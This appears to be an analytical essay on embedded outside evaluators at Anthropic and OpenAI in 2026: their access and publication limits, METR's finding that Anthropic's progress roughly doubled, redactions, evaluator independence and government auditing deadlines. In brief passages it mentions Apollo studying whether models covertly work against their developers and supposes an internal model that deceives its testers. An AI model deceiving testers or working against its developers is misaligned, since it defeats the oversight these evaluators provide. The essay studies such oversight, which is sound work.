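| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can redact a report but not veto it |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, using selected models, training data and monitoring records | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
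| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and a handful of models with their raw reasoning | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns |

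Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and hopes to do a fuller assessment in 2027. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four outside evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

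The rule about conversations may matter more than the lack of Slack access. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. This is nearly the opposite of the anonymous channel for raising concerns that lab employees asked for in 2024.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is also serious, because labs' most capable models are often unreleased. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its testers, it can tell OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it cannot tell the public.

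OpenAI's outside evaluators won some useful rights. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still withhold facts, but it will be harder for it to hide that it has done so.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first big assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on it full-time for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

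METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The conclusion therefore rests partly on METR's judgement. The report discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot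 see most of the basis for that judgement.

Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, especially for a company that wants the field to slow down, but it would also justify withholding nearly anything embarrassing about how fast the company is moving. METR was at least able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Later that month OpenAI released data on how its models' ability to predict text had improved over time, so labs can apparently publish some evidence about their own pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the release an excellent sign.

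METR also checked Anthropic's public risk report from August, which stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

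The public sentence was accurate if Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was right, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean well below 2, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. An evaluator who can compare a lab's private documents with its public ones gives outsiders something like the overheard conversation in the solar experiments, at least until staff start writing private documents with evaluators in mind.

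In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR's review may have contributed to this conclusion, but its view of the July models cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic based the conclusion on what it expected from future models.

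### Why criticism is worth more than praise

A friendly evaluator and an independent one will both praise a lab that deserves it, so readers cannot tell from a favourable review whether the evaluator was independent.

A good review is stronger evidence that a lab is safe when outsiders know the evaluator is independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 100 labs are hiding a serious problem. Half of all evaluators are friendly and approve of whatever they see, and the other half are independent and find a hidden problem four times out of five. Of the 50 labs with a problem, 25 get a good review from a friendly evaluator, and 5 get one from an independent evaluator who missed the problem. The 50 labs without a problem all get good reviews too. So 30 of the 80 labs with good reviews, or 38%, have a hidden problem, which is not much lower than the 50% among all labs. If outsiders know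 that every evaluator is independent, the share falls to 10 of the 60 labs with good reviews, or 17%.

METR's statement that the July models were low-risk deserves more weight because METR criticised Anthropic in the same review. This single critical review shows that METR is independent, which also makes its later praise more believable.

Real evaluators are harder to tell apart. A shrewd evaluator who was friendly to the lab would include a mild criticism, and this one was not entirely bad for Anthropic. Two weeks before the company's shares began trading, investors could read in AP (2026) that it was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A report that Anthropic's monitoring had failed would have been a harder test of whether the company will tolerate bad news.

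### From one lab's promise to a deadline for six

Labs were discussing outside checks before Amodei made his promise. In July, Demis Hassabis had proposed an American standards body modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already in talks about it (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). METR had also carried out pilot risk assessments with five companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta.

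But those talks were about testing before release. Putting outsiders inside a lab with an employee's access is a more specific idea, and Altman promised it on the same day as Amodei in nearly the same words, which is fairly good evidence of imitation. Three days later, news came out that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require leading labs to embed evaluators.

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI). The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, including one to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. When OpenAI announced its four agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat, though he was glad to see the agreements because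 nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them. OpenAI copied Anthropic's wording almost at once, but its later actions look more like its commitment to the government.

Government pressure is the likelier explanation for the other companies. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Six companies rarely make the same decision with the same deadline just because one of them set an example, and Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, would have less reason to follow an AI lab.

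Anthropic may have influenced the government instead. The accord came only 17 days after Amodei's essay, and he notes that it advocated steps similar to his own. Holden Karnofsky has observed that policymakers prefer to require what labs already do, which would also fit this explanation. But Hassabis's proposal and the summer's security incidents could have led officials to the same idea.

Once all six companies have auditors, outsiders will not be able to tell labs apart by whether they have one. Compulsory certification in the chemical industry had the same problem. Outsiders will instead have to compare what each auditor can see and publish. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January, a month after the auditors start, so the first auditors may have little to measure a company against.

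### Friends, free tokens and funders

Many of the people who know how to evaluate advanced AI used to work at the labs. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reports that critics are suspicious of safety groups because the groups employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of the labs' models, and take money from funders focused on existential risk. Sceptics in the industry told Olson that Anthropic's competitors would find METR unacceptable because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

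In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes the harshest case against METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

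METR's best response to concerns about its financial independence is that it accepts no payment for this work. The labs do give it free access to models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it also tests some models without their developers' involvement. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Anthropic's main competitor signed an agreement with METR within about two months, disproving the prediction that competitors would reject it.

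Friendship is harder to deal with. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that researchers at rival labs read one another's public reports for practical ideas but seldom find enough detail to use them. Publishing the evidence would also help good practices spread. This is a good answer in principle, but Anthropic's redactions weakened it in the assessment where outsiders most needed to check METR's judgement.

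Gyges is right about power: a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, but either lab could end its arrangement, so an evaluator who fears losing access has a reason to soften criticism. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. The FRONTIER Act would at least make embedding compulsory. Until something like it passes, the evaluators' main leverage is the embarrassment a lab would suffer by removing them.

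### What a lab could still hide

The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, before the 2024 presidential election, that labs urgently needed ways to prove they were not endangering others. His argument involves second-order beliefs, though he does not use the term. A lab finds it easier to be careful when it knows its rivals are being careful, and if it can't know, it will be tempted to cut corners to keep up.

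Convincing evidence often contains secrets, so Brundage suggests having neutral auditors confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence for it. He is encouraged by arms control, where nuclear rivals have let each other's inspectors into weapons facilities, and inspectors regularly check chemical factories for weapons production without revealing the factories' trade secrets. He also recommends laws that require disclosure, so that no company is disadvantaged by being the only one to share. Such laws would partly address Anthropic's reason for its redactions.

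Chips are harder to inspect than missiles, however, because the same chips can run a safety experiment or train a more dangerous model. A lab could also choose which model its auditors see, one of the tricks Brundage warns about. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access than it was first promised. Managers can also settle awkward questions by phone, where evaluators may not see the discussion. For such cases Brundage wants large rewards for whistleblowers, like those American regulators pay for reporting financial fraud, so that a lab could not count on everybody involved staying quiet.

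METR is well placed to check the November delay because chips are harder to hide than conversations and it has already looked at Anthropic's data on training compute. Anthropic would probably redact the detailed records, since it lists compute as commercially sensitive, but METR could still state in a sentence whether the training run had stopped.
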